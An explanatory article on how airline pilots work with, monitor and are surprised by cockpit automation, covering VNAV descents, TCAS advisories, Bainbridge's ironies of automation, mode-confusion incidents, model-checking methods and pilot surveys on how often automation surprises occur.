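# How pilots trust, monitor and are surprised by cockpit automation and AI decision aids

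## What does automation do in a cockpit, and what is left to the pilot?

Cockpit automation is the set of systems that steer an aircraft, manage its speed or advise its crew without continuous input from a pilot. In 1912, the Sperry Corporation built an autopilot that could hold an aircraft level on a set heading, according to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from CASA, Australia's aviation regulator. Jet airliners added the autothrottle, which moves the engine thrust levers, and later the flight management system, which navigates a whole route and calculates the altitude and speed to fly. These systems save fuel and fly more precisely than people can, and they helped reduce airliner crews to two pilots.

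Automation has also changed the pilot's job. For much of a flight, pilots are what Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, call system managers: they give the automation instructions, monitor it, and step in when plans change or something unexpected happens. Nearly all of this automation is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules in advance. AI assistants, whose behaviour comes at least partly from data or simulation, are newer, and researchers know much less about how pilots work with them.

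### One descent, step by step

A descent from cruising altitude shows how the parts of the automation work together. The names below are Boeing's; Airbus uses different names for much the same functions.

Well before the descent, one pilot enters the arrival route into the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen. The route is a string of waypoints, some with conditions attached, such as crossing a certain point at 12,000 feet. The pilot also enters the forecast winds. The flight management computer uses these entries and a model of the aircraft's performance to calculate a path, fixed relative to the ground, from cruising altitude down towards the runway. The point where the path leaves cruising altitude is called the top of descent. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) explains that an aircraft on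 an unobstructed path of this kind can descend at the desired speed with its engines at idle. The calculation also allows for altitude restrictions and the 250-knot speed limit below 10,000 feet.

When the air traffic controller clears the flight to a lower altitude, the pilot dials that altitude into the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. Two buttons on the same panel make the aircraft follow the computed route. Lateral navigation (LNAV) controls the track across the map, and vertical navigation (VNAV) controls the path downward. LNAV and VNAV are modes, which are states of the automation that determine what it controls and which target it follows. The panel also has simpler modes. In heading select, the autopilot turns the aircraft to the heading the pilot has dialled, and in level change, the aircraft climbs or descends to the dialled altitude.

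At the top of descent, the thrust levers move back to idle and the nose drops. The flight management computer supplies the targets, while the autopilot and autothrottle do the flying. The autopilot can use pitch, the angle of the nose, to keep the aircraft on its path while the autothrottle controls speed. Alternatively, thrust can stay at idle while the autopilot uses pitch to hold the speed, and the aircraft descends at whatever rate results. The vertical navigation function (VNAV) switches between these arrangements without any action by the pilot. If the aircraft started down late and is above its path, VNAV sets idle thrust, may raise the target speed, and displays a message telling the pilot to extend the airbrakes, panels that add drag. If the aircraft started down early, it usually descends at a fixed, gentler rate until it meets the path. Sherry and colleagues counted six behaviours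 that the one VNAV button could produce during descent. Typical software of the period chose its altitude target from sixteen candidates and its speed target from twenty-six.

The difference matters when, for example, a controller asks the crew to descend faster and the pilot extends the airbrakes. If the automation is using pitch to hold speed, the descent steepens. If it is using pitch to hold the path, the rate of descent stays the same and the autothrottle eventually adds thrust to offset the drag.

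The pilot's remaining task is to watch what the automation does. The mode display, or flight mode annunciator, is a row of short labels on the main flight instrument that shows the active modes for thrust, pitch and direction. A map shows progress along the route. But Sherry and colleagues report that pilots work out what VNAV is doing mainly from the aircraft's altitude, rate of descent and nose angle, and from the position of the thrust levers. The labels are a secondary source, and they do not always identify the active behaviour, because one label may stand for several of the six behaviours.

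How the aircraft flies depends heavily on what the pilots enter into the computer. One pilot told Sarter and Woods about a flight that had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet until controllers held it at 29,000. The crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the displayed top of descent, the aircraft stayed level, even though autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were engaged. By the time the crew started the descent, its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path.

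Controllers also interrupt computed descents by ordering a turn or a level-off, and pilots then go back to the simpler modes. In a survey of 203 pilots at a large US airline, cited by Sherry and colleagues, 73% used VNAV in the climb, 20% in the descent and 5% on approach. These figures are at least 25 years old and are no guide to present habits, but they do show that pilots choose how much of the automation to use. A pilot may change that choice several times in ten minutes.

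### Aids that warn or recommend

Everything in the descent so far moves the controls. A decision aid does not: it warns, diagnoses or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An early example is the ground proximity warning system, which became mandatory on US airliners in 1974. It measured height with a radar altimeter, calculated the trend and sounded an alarm when the ground was coming up too fast. Pilots did not fully trust the first versions, according to Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, because the equipment could detect terrain directly beneath the aircraft but not a mountain ahead. (Miller and colleagues class it as a simple form of AI, a looser use of the term than one that requires learning from data.)

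The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, goes further and recommends a manoeuvre. The US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA, describes how the version for airliners, TCAS II, works. A unit on board sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and obtains their range, bearing and, usually, altitude. It then estimates the time left before the two aircraft are closest:

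time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing

Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots are 30 seconds from closest approach. When that time falls below a threshold and the altitudes are also too close, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and sees an amber symbol on a display. This traffic advisory helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory follows, such as "Climb, climb", with a green band on the vertical speed instrument marking the rates to fly and a red band marking those to avoid. The first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach and the second 15 to 35 seconds before, depending on altitude, according to an FAA briefing (2012).

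The software chooses a manoeuvre by modelling a climb and a descent and comparing the vertical gap each would leave. It avoids sending the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative leaves enough room, and it normally picks the mildest manoeuvre that provides enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In the standard installation, the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, and the calculation is based on the pilot starting within five seconds.

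The word "recommended" is slightly misleading here, because a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation", according to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. But that benefit depends on how pilots respond. In 2002 a passenger aircraft and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after a crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS and flew against the TCAS advisory. Pilots also sometimes misunderstood the call "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster, when it always meant to climb or descend more slowly. The next version of the software replaced it with "Level off, level off".

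A few devices fall between advising the pilot and controlling the aircraft. The stick pusher, for instance, moves the control column forward if a pilot fails to correct an approaching stall, the condition in which the wings lose lift.

### Four stages that designers can automate

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, went beyond the distinction between advice and control by dividing automation into four stages that roughly follow how people process information. They argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the stage of choosing an action, a computer might list the options, recommend one, act unless a person vetoes it in time, or act without human input. TCAS and VNAV are classified differently under this scheme.

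| Stage | TCAS II | VNAV during a descent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Queries the transponders of nearby aircraft | Takes position, altitude and speed from sensors |
| Analysing it | Calculates time to closest approach | Compares the aircraft's position with the computed path |
| Choosing an action | Recommends one vertical manoeuvre | Selects targets and modes |
| Carrying it out | The pilot flies the manoeuvre | Autopilot and autothrottle fly it |

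The last row matters most for the pilot's awareness. A pilot can hardly fly a TCAS manoeuvre without knowing about it, but VNAV can run through all four stages while the pilot is looking at something else. It is safer to use the four stages to describe equipment than to predict what a crew will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher's commentary, agree that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems do, since the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information.

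### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the supervisor's position. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. The paper starts from a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

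People are poor at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If designers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, even an attentive supervisor cannot verify its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

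Taking over from automation is harder without practice. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target, where an experienced one would bring it to the new level with a few smooth actions. People also recall knowledge less well when they rarely use it, and an operator who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects doesn't have that time and cannot shut the aircraft down in mid-air. The pilot therefore needs more skill than in normal flying, despite having had less practice than before automation. So Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment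 in training.

This is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, and cockpits differ from chemical plants. Two pilots share the monitoring, radio calls and checks break up the monotony, and airlines regularly train their crews in simulators. We therefore need studies of pilots to show how much their monitoring and flying decline. Still, CASA accepts the point about monitoring, and adds that automation moved human error elsewhere, though designers had hoped to eliminate it. Its booklet describes an Emirates Airbus A340 leaving Melbourne in March 2009. The first officer entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes, instead of 362.9, into the device that calculates take-off speeds. None of the four pilots on board noticed how slowly the aircraft was accelerating. It ran off the end of the runway before climbing away, and hit ground equipment.

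*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the habit of treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that people's ability to adapt is indispensable, and that few of the field's usual remedies would work without it. This is compatible with Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which remarks that it would be odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

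### The terms and the test settings

Testing such claims on pilots requires terms for what pilots think and do. A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. A pilot who believes that airbrakes always steepen a descent has a faulty mental model. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and time.

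Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation act, or acting on its output. The two often go together, but a busy pilot may leave an autopilot they doubt engaged, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may switch it off to practise flying by hand. Miller and colleagues describe the ideal as calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the automation can do.

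Researchers measure these things in two main settings. The first is the full flight simulator, which airlines use to train and examine pilots. It replicates a particular aircraft's cockpit on a moving platform, with a simulated view of the outside world. Cheaper fixed-base simulators don't move. Sarter and Woods used one to observe crews learning to fly an aircraft with electronic displays. In simulators, researchers can give real crews failures that would be too dangerous to create in flight. But sessions are expensive, so samples tend to be small, and pilots in a simulator generally expect something to go wrong.

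The second setting is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer program that Comstock and Arnegard introduced at NASA in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (1992). It presents four tasks at once, each a simplified version of something a crew does in flight. The participant watches lights and gauges for abnormal readings, keeps a drifting target inside a marked area with a joystick, answers radio messages, and switches pumps to hold fuel tanks at the right level. Many versions have followed, including the US Army one that Vogl (2024) describes. The battery typically also includes a measure of workload.

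In the later version, NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, the experimenter can leave each task manual or automate it, which makes the program convenient for studying reliance. A researcher can automate the monitoring of the gauges, make the automation miss a set share of faults, and count how many the participant catches while busy with the joystick and the pumps. Participants need not be pilots, so large samples are affordable. However, the test is less realistic than flying, because a participant who overlooks a faulty gauge loses only a few points, and the automation must fail far more often than any certified autopilot does to yield enough data in one session.

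## What is an automation surprise, and how does one arise?

The flight that stayed level at its displayed top of descent was an automation surprise. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) use this term in *Automation surprises* for situations in which the automation surprises the crew by doing, or failing to do, something. On that flight, it surprised the crew by not starting the descent they expected.

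An automation surprise usually starts to develop some time before the crew notices anything wrong. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how the crew first misunderstands what the automation is set up to do, what it is doing or what it will do next. The crew is surprised later, when the aircraft does something they did not expect. Pilots then ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

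The misunderstanding behind an automation surprise may start with a wrong entry or an unnoticed change of mode. Mode confusion is a crew's mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do. It is a common source of surprises, but not the only one. The research in this section concerns conventional automation.

### The conditions that make surprises likely

Woods and Sarter concluded from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew's mental model of the automation has gaps, and the crew gets weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

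The word "immediately" matters because the pilot has often asked for the action, but much earlier. For example, a pilot might dial in 9,000 feet, select a climb and turn to other work. Near 9,000 feet, the autopilot changes from the climb mode to a capture mode, which gradually flattens the climb, and then to a mode that holds the altitude. These are called indirect mode changes because the automation switches modes based on its internal logic, conditions it has sensed or an earlier entry, without the pilot selecting the new mode at that moment. The changes are helpful, since the pilot wanted the aircraft to level off, but the pilot does not control when they happen, and a knob or button may do something different afterward.

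Gaps in a pilot's mental model of the automation can last for years if the pilot's rule for predicting its behavior works on most flights. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research showing that some pilots wrongly think all vertical navigation modes take their altitude targets from the programmed flight plan.

Feedback about mode changes can be weak. The same research shows that pilots miss 30 to 40% of these changes, even though a green box appears for a while around the new label on the mode display. When a change is indirect, the pilot has no particular reason to look at the label at that moment. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint they heard as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." A pilot who does see the new label still has to work out what it means for the next few minutes of flight. Altitude and speed need less interpretation, and pilots check them anyway.

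This helps to explain why crews usually discover their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour. For example, the aircraft flies past the top of descent without descending, or through its target altitude without levelling off. By then it is already in the wrong place, and the crew may have little time to correct it. An aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute gains 500 feet in less than eight seconds.

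### How an aircraft can climb away from its new altitude

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* analyses an incident that a crew reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1989. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had just left 26,500 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the autopilot had already entered capture mode, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed the gentle climb. At 28,500 feet the controller asked for their altitude, and the captain started an immediate descent. If the rate of climb was steady, the aircraft had been going the wrong way for more than six minutes, possibly into airspace assigned to another flight.

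In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot has set. The autopilot levels it off at the altitude in the selection window only if the aircraft has not yet passed that altitude. If the pilot selects an altitude the aircraft has already passed, the autopilot will not level it off and the climb continues.

Capture mode follows a different rule, based on the altitude the autopilot stores when it enters the mode (the capture-start altitude). If the pilot then selects a new altitude above the capture-start altitude during a climb, the aircraft flies to the new altitude and levels off, even if it has to descend. If the new altitude is below the capture-start altitude, the autopilot abandons the capture, returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

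The table follows an example from *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001), which treats the autopilot as a state machine, meaning a list of possible states and rules for moving between them. In the pilot's simple and plausible mental model, an aircraft in capture mode always goes to the altitude in the window.

| Event | Autopilot's state | Pilot's assumed state | Same outcome? |
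|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 27,000 feet and a climb of 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed; will level off at 27,000 | Vertical speed; will level off at 27,000 | Yes |
| Aircraft passes 25,000 feet | Capture; will level off at 27,000; has stored 25,000 | Capture; will level off at 27,000 | Yes |
| At 26,000 feet, pilot selects 24,500 after a revised clearance | Vertical speed; will climb without limit | Capture; will descend to 24,500 and level off | **No: they part here** |
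| Aircraft passes 27,000 feet | Vertical speed; will climb without limit | Capture; will descend to 24,500 and level off | No |

The indirect mode change in the second row does no harm by itself. The pilot does not know about the stored number, but the aircraft would still have levelled off at 27,000 feet as expected if the clearance had not been revised. The disagreement begins when the pilot turns the knob, and it becomes obvious only as the aircraft keeps climbing.

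With other settings, the aircraft would have behaved consistently with the pilot's mental model. If the pilot had selected 27,500 or 26,500 feet, the aircraft would have climbed to that altitude and levelled off. If the pilot had selected 25,500 feet, it would have stopped climbing, descended to that altitude and levelled off. Only the selection below 25,000 feet leads to an endless climb. A pilot could therefore use the simple rule successfully many times before it failed.

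Degani and Heymann found that neither the manual nor the training courses gave the capture-start rule, and they considered it practically unknown among pilots. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 89 airline pilots a similar scenario. About half explained it correctly, so some pilots understand the general cause. But explaining afterwards that capture mode was responsible is easier than predicting what the aircraft will do. The capture-start altitude varies with the rate of climb, among other things, and the display does not show it. To learn it, a pilot would have to notice the exact moment the mode changed, read the moving altitude scale and remember the number.

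Rushby goes further, concluding that no mental model based on the information normally available to the pilot can always predict this autopilot. The simple model in the table fails when the aircraft climbs without limit. The training manual suggests another model, in which changing the altitude during capture returns the autopilot to ordinary vertical speed mode. A pilot with that model would expect an unlimited climb after selecting 25,500 feet, and would be surprised when the aircraft descended. Combining the two models doesn't help, because the outcome depends on a number the pilot cannot see.

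The crew in the 1989 incident called the behaviour a design flaw and proposed that the aircraft should never climb above its last assigned altitude after a pilot selects a lower one. Rushby agrees that the design is flawed, but thinks that this change would prevent the deviation while the autopilot would still be hard to understand. Two other changes would solve both problems. Designers could add a light beside the altitude window to show whether the aircraft will level off, or change the logic so that a new selection during capture always sends the aircraft to the selected altitude.

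### Searching for disagreements by computer

An analyst can draw up a table like the one above by hand if there are only a few modes, but with more modes and buttons, there are soon too many possible sequences. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a computer can do the comparison. In model checking, a program explores every state that a system's rules allow it to reach. Rushby describes the pilot's mental model as a second state machine and runs it alongside the automation's.

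The main example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so the autopilot was ready to level the aircraft off. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which took the autopilot out of that mode. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had in fact been armed, but the autopilot had disarmed it on entering capture mode, just before the captain's adjustment cancelled that mode.

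Rushby's description of the autopilot needed only two variables: which of four modes was active, and whether capture was armed. A few rules described what happened when the pilot pressed each button, when the aircraft came near the selected altitude and when it arrived there. The mental model was simpler still. The pilot expects a level-off after arming the capture, and continues to expect it until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms the capture. The program then had to check one condition in every state it could reach:

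pilot expects a level-off = capture is armed, or capture mode is active

The two sides must both be true or both be false. If they differ, the program, called Murφ, stops and prints the sequence of events that led to the disagreement. In this case it found a disagreement in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it printed, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude and enters capture mode, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. The pilot still expects the aircraft to level off, but nothing will make it do so. This is essentially what happened in the simulator.

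Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining the logic by hand, and had suggested a repair. When Rushby added their changes to the description, the program found that pressing the altitude hold button now disarmed a capture that the pilot still believed was armed. Correcting that disagreement exposed another, in which the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the capture, but the aircraft had already entered capture mode and would level off anyway. After one more change, the program found no disagreements in the seven remaining states.

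Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. This produced many disagreements. When the cockpit had a light showing whether capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before doing anything, these disagreements no longer led to surprises after the pilot's own actions.

For this method, the analyst must supply a description of the automation's rules, a plausible mental model, and a definition of what it means for the two to agree. The description can be crude. Rushby used only eleven altitudes to model the autopilot from the 1989 incident, and the program found the unlimited climb after exploring a few hundred states. Someone still has to know the rules and write them down, which is feasible for conventional automation but much harder for an AI assistant that learned its behaviour from data.

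The mental model is more of a guess, because analysts cannot observe it directly and rely on training manuals and the judgement of specialists. If the program finds no disagreements, this shows only that the described automation matches one assumed mental model. The check does not cover a pilot who forgets the right model under pressure or is too busy to apply it. Rushby also did not know how accurately the description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and offered the example to explain the method.

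Both of Rushby's examples started from surprises that had already happened, so finding them again is limited evidence that the method can predict new ones. The problems it exposed in the proposed repair are better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer had not reported them. The usual alternative, asking test pilots to fly a prototype in a simulator, involves real people but covers only a small fraction of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with computer simulations to find problems early in design. *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* (Heymann and Degani) applies formal methods earlier, with a procedure for generating the interface and the user manual.

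### Surprise and startle

Surprise is easy to confuse with startle, especially since one event can cause both. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues define surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a bodily reaction to a stimulus that is sudden, intense or threatening.

The crew in the 1989 incident could be surprised without being startled, because their aircraft was climbing slowly and smoothly and they learned of the error from a routine question over the radio. A pilot can also be startled without being surprised, as when an instructor warns that a loud alarm is about to sound and the pilot still flinches.

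Startle and surprise affect a pilot differently. Startle suddenly increases stress, which can interfere with thinking and control of the aircraft. After a surprise, the pilot has to find a new explanation that fits what is happening. This takes mental effort, and stress makes it harder.

Landman and colleagues tested the effect of surprise on 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot recovered from the same stall twice, once after a warning and once without. Before the unexpected stall, the researchers told the pilots to expect illusions of motion. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Questionnaires and physiological measurements showed that the unexpected stall mainly increased surprise and, to a lesser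 extent, startle.

The result suggests that pilots may struggle with a procedure they practised minutes earlier if the situation doesn't match what they had in mind. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate surprise, because the rating task also drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments. The researchers also caused the stall with a sudden tailwind and a hidden change to the aircraft's trim, so it wasn't an automation surprise.

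### Borderline cases

A crew that understands the modes can still be surprised if the automation receives bad data. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a Challenger business jet on approach with its autopilot engaged. The indicator for the glideslope, a radio signal that marks the descent path, suddenly swung from one end of its scale to the other and back. The autopilot locked on to a false signal and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed 300 to 400 feet before the pilot disconnected the autopilot. This was an automation surprise because the crew did not expect the climb, even though the autopilot had followed its rules and they were not mistaken about its mode.

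A faulty sensor can have the same effect, and Mauro and colleagues list undetected sensor failures among the causes of automation surprise. Knowing the modes better would do little to prevent such surprises. This supports Mauro's argument, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, that surprises with different causes need different remedies.

Automation can also surprise a crew by doing what its designers intended. In another scenario from Mauro and colleagues, an aircraft takes off from a short runway towards a hill. The pilot engages the autopilot and immediately presses the heading select button to turn away, but the aircraft continues straight ahead. The autopilot will not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, and most aircraft neither display that altitude nor let the crew change it. A designer could truthfully say that the system "performed as designed", which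 is what Woods and Sarter heard when they showed designers evidence of such problems. It is still a surprise, because the definition depends on what the crew expected. A pilot who knew about the limit would not be surprised by the flight path, but might be just as unhappy with it.

It is hardest to say whether a surprise occurred when the crew never notices anything wrong. Suppose the controller in the 1989 incident had not asked for the aircraft's altitude and had instead cleared the crew to climb to 29,000 feet. The pilots might have selected the new altitude and flown on without ever learning that they had climbed when they should have descended. This would count as a surprise lasting several minutes if the term means any event in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, but not if it means something the crew feels. Rushby uses the broader meaning and calls the MD-88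 problem a surprise whether or not the aircraft overshoots its altitude.

The broader meaning is more useful for safety, because an aircraft at the wrong altitude is a hazard whether or not its crew has noticed the error. But it is hard to use in a survey, since pilots can report only the surprises they noticed.

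## How often are pilots surprised, and why?

The main estimate for everyday airline flying is about three automation surprises per pilot per year, based on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots (De Boer and Hurts, 2017, *Automation surprise*). Like all the data in this section, it concerns conventional automation.

The researchers asked 200 pilots to think of the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 recalled an event. One pilot was already on approach when the crew programmed a new approach into the flight management computer. If lateral navigation is engaged, this can make the aircraft turn back towards the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

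Most of the events were about as harmless as that one. In roughly a tenth of them, the aircraft ended up in what the industry calls an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed that reduces the margin of safety. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft. The yearly figures follow from simple arithmetic:

3 surprises a year × 0.1 = 0.3 undesired states a year, or one in about three years

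This agrees with a second paper on the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), which estimates that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once in three years. De Boer and Hurts give a range of one to three years. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. Undesired states are rare for one pilot, but an airline with 1,000 pilots could expect them to report about 300 a year. The number of separate events would be lower, since two pilots on the same flight may both count the same one.

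Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

### What a survey can count

These numbers depend on what pilots noticed, remembered and chose to report. De Boer and Hurts recruited volunteers through the Dutch pilots' union, websites and briefings before flights. A notice on a pilots' forum, *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, seems to have recruited for the same survey, because its writer was at the same university and also had 20 questions. The writer named automation surprise as the subject, so pilots who remembered being surprised may have been more likely to respond, which would make the estimate too high. One person who replied to the notice asked whether hindsight would bias the pilots' recollections.

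Other errors push the estimate down, since pilots forget small surprises and never notice others. Asking for the most recent event is a sensible way to keep pilots from choosing their most dramatic one, but the last event they remember may not be the last that happened. If serious events are easier to remember, surprises happen more than three times a year and a smaller share of them are serious than the answers suggest. The answers are also probably more than a decade old.

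A later survey gives a similar figure. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (2022) used questions modelled on the Dutch ones and had 145 respondents, most of whom flew the Boeing 737. They reported an average of two mode confusions in the previous year (margin of error 0.4), and a third reported none. We would expect a lower number than in the Dutch survey, because that survey also counted other kinds of surprise and because the Brazilian pilots answered in June 2021, after a year in which the pandemic had reduced flying. They considered approach, go-around and descent the most confusing phases of flight, and the variants of VNAV had confused them more often than any other modes.

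More recent surveys cover startle and surprise from any cause, and none estimates a yearly rate of automation surprises. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) found that 91% of 239 pilots at one European airline had experienced startle or surprise in flight. For *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025) asked 92 pilots, most from airlines, which events had startled or surprised them. Automation surprise was the most common answer, ahead of engine failures and lightning strikes. It also had one of the highest ratings for mental workload, though only ten pilots rated it.

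Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2025) collected 207 events from helicopter pilots in *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*. Automation surprise accounted for 19 of them, ranking fourth behind failures with no clear cause, bird strikes and accidental flight into cloud. Helicopter pilots fly by hand more, so they have fewer opportunities for this kind of surprise. Both surveys included automation surprise in a short list of answers, which may have prompted some pilots to choose it.

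Incident reports tend to cover more serious surprises. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the reports that US airline crews sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012 and found 234 automation surprises. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. This is consistent with the Dutch figure of a tenth, because pilots are much more likely to write a report when the aircraft has gone somewhere it shouldn't. We can't use these reports to estimate how common surprises are, since nobody knows how many go unreported. But they contain much more detail about what led up to each event than a questionnaire does.

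Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 of the 234 cases. In 140 of these (66%), pilots had made an error in operating the automation. In 73 of the 140, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, for example by reprogramming the route after a late change. Equipment trouble had prompted another fifth of the errors. The remaining 28% had no such trigger, so "pilot error" would not fully explain most of these events. More than half of all the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when controllers change their instructions most often and crews have the least time to enter them.

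### Two explanations

A keyboard error explains why the automation did the wrong thing, but not why the crew expected something else or took so long to find out. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations.

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the first explanation in 2010. It starts with a pilot who trusts the automation too much. Because the automation nearly always works, the pilot checks it less often, or looks at the instruments without taking in what they show. Nothing bad happens, which encourages the pilot to check even less, a process known as learned carelessness. The pilot's situation awareness declines, so the pilot is unprepared when the automation eventually does something unexpected. On this account, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency and to automation bias, which means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for information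 oneself.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed the second in 2016. In their account, a crew trying to make sense of a complicated situation has a working explanation of what is going on, which the researchers call a frame, and uses it to interpret each new observation. Pilots can overlook or explain away an observation that does not fit. They are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore, and then have to question the frame and find a better one. The remedy here is to prepare crews for surprise, for instance by training them in scenarios with ambiguous or conflicting information.

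Both explanations could apply to the flight that stayed level at its displayed top of descent because the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. The crew may have stopped checking because descents nearly always start on time. Or they may have been attentive but believed the descent would start at the displayed point, and had no reason to doubt it until their speed fell. An observer in the cockpit might have seen the same thing in either case.

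### Three tests on the Dutch data

De Boer and Dekker looked for questions on which the two explanations would lead to different answers, and found three in the survey.

One question was whether the surprise had reduced the pilot's trust in the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey had written that even a single contradictory experience may reduce trust considerably. A pilot who has instead misunderstood the situation can correct the misunderstanding and trust the automation as before. Of the 180 pilots, 106 (59%) reported no change in trust, 57 reported a small reduction, and only 17 (9%) rated the reduction in the upper half of the six-point scale.

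This result fits the second explanation better, but it is weak evidence against the first. A typical pilot in the sample had 7,500 hours of experience and had probably been through many surprises, so they would have learned little from one more. Pilots who realised they had typed in the wrong number also had no reason to blame the automation. De Boer and Dekker report a very small p-value, but it shows only that the answers were not spread evenly across the six points of the scale, and neither explanation implies that they would be.

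De Boer and Dekker also asked pilots who had discovered the surprise. They reasoned that a complacent pilot would need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem, whereas a pilot making sense of the situation could notice it unaided. Of the 176 pilots who answered, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% received an alert and 5% heard it from the other pilot. Air traffic control did not discover any. In the Brazilian survey, 81% noticed the confusion themselves and 17% learned of it from the other pilot.

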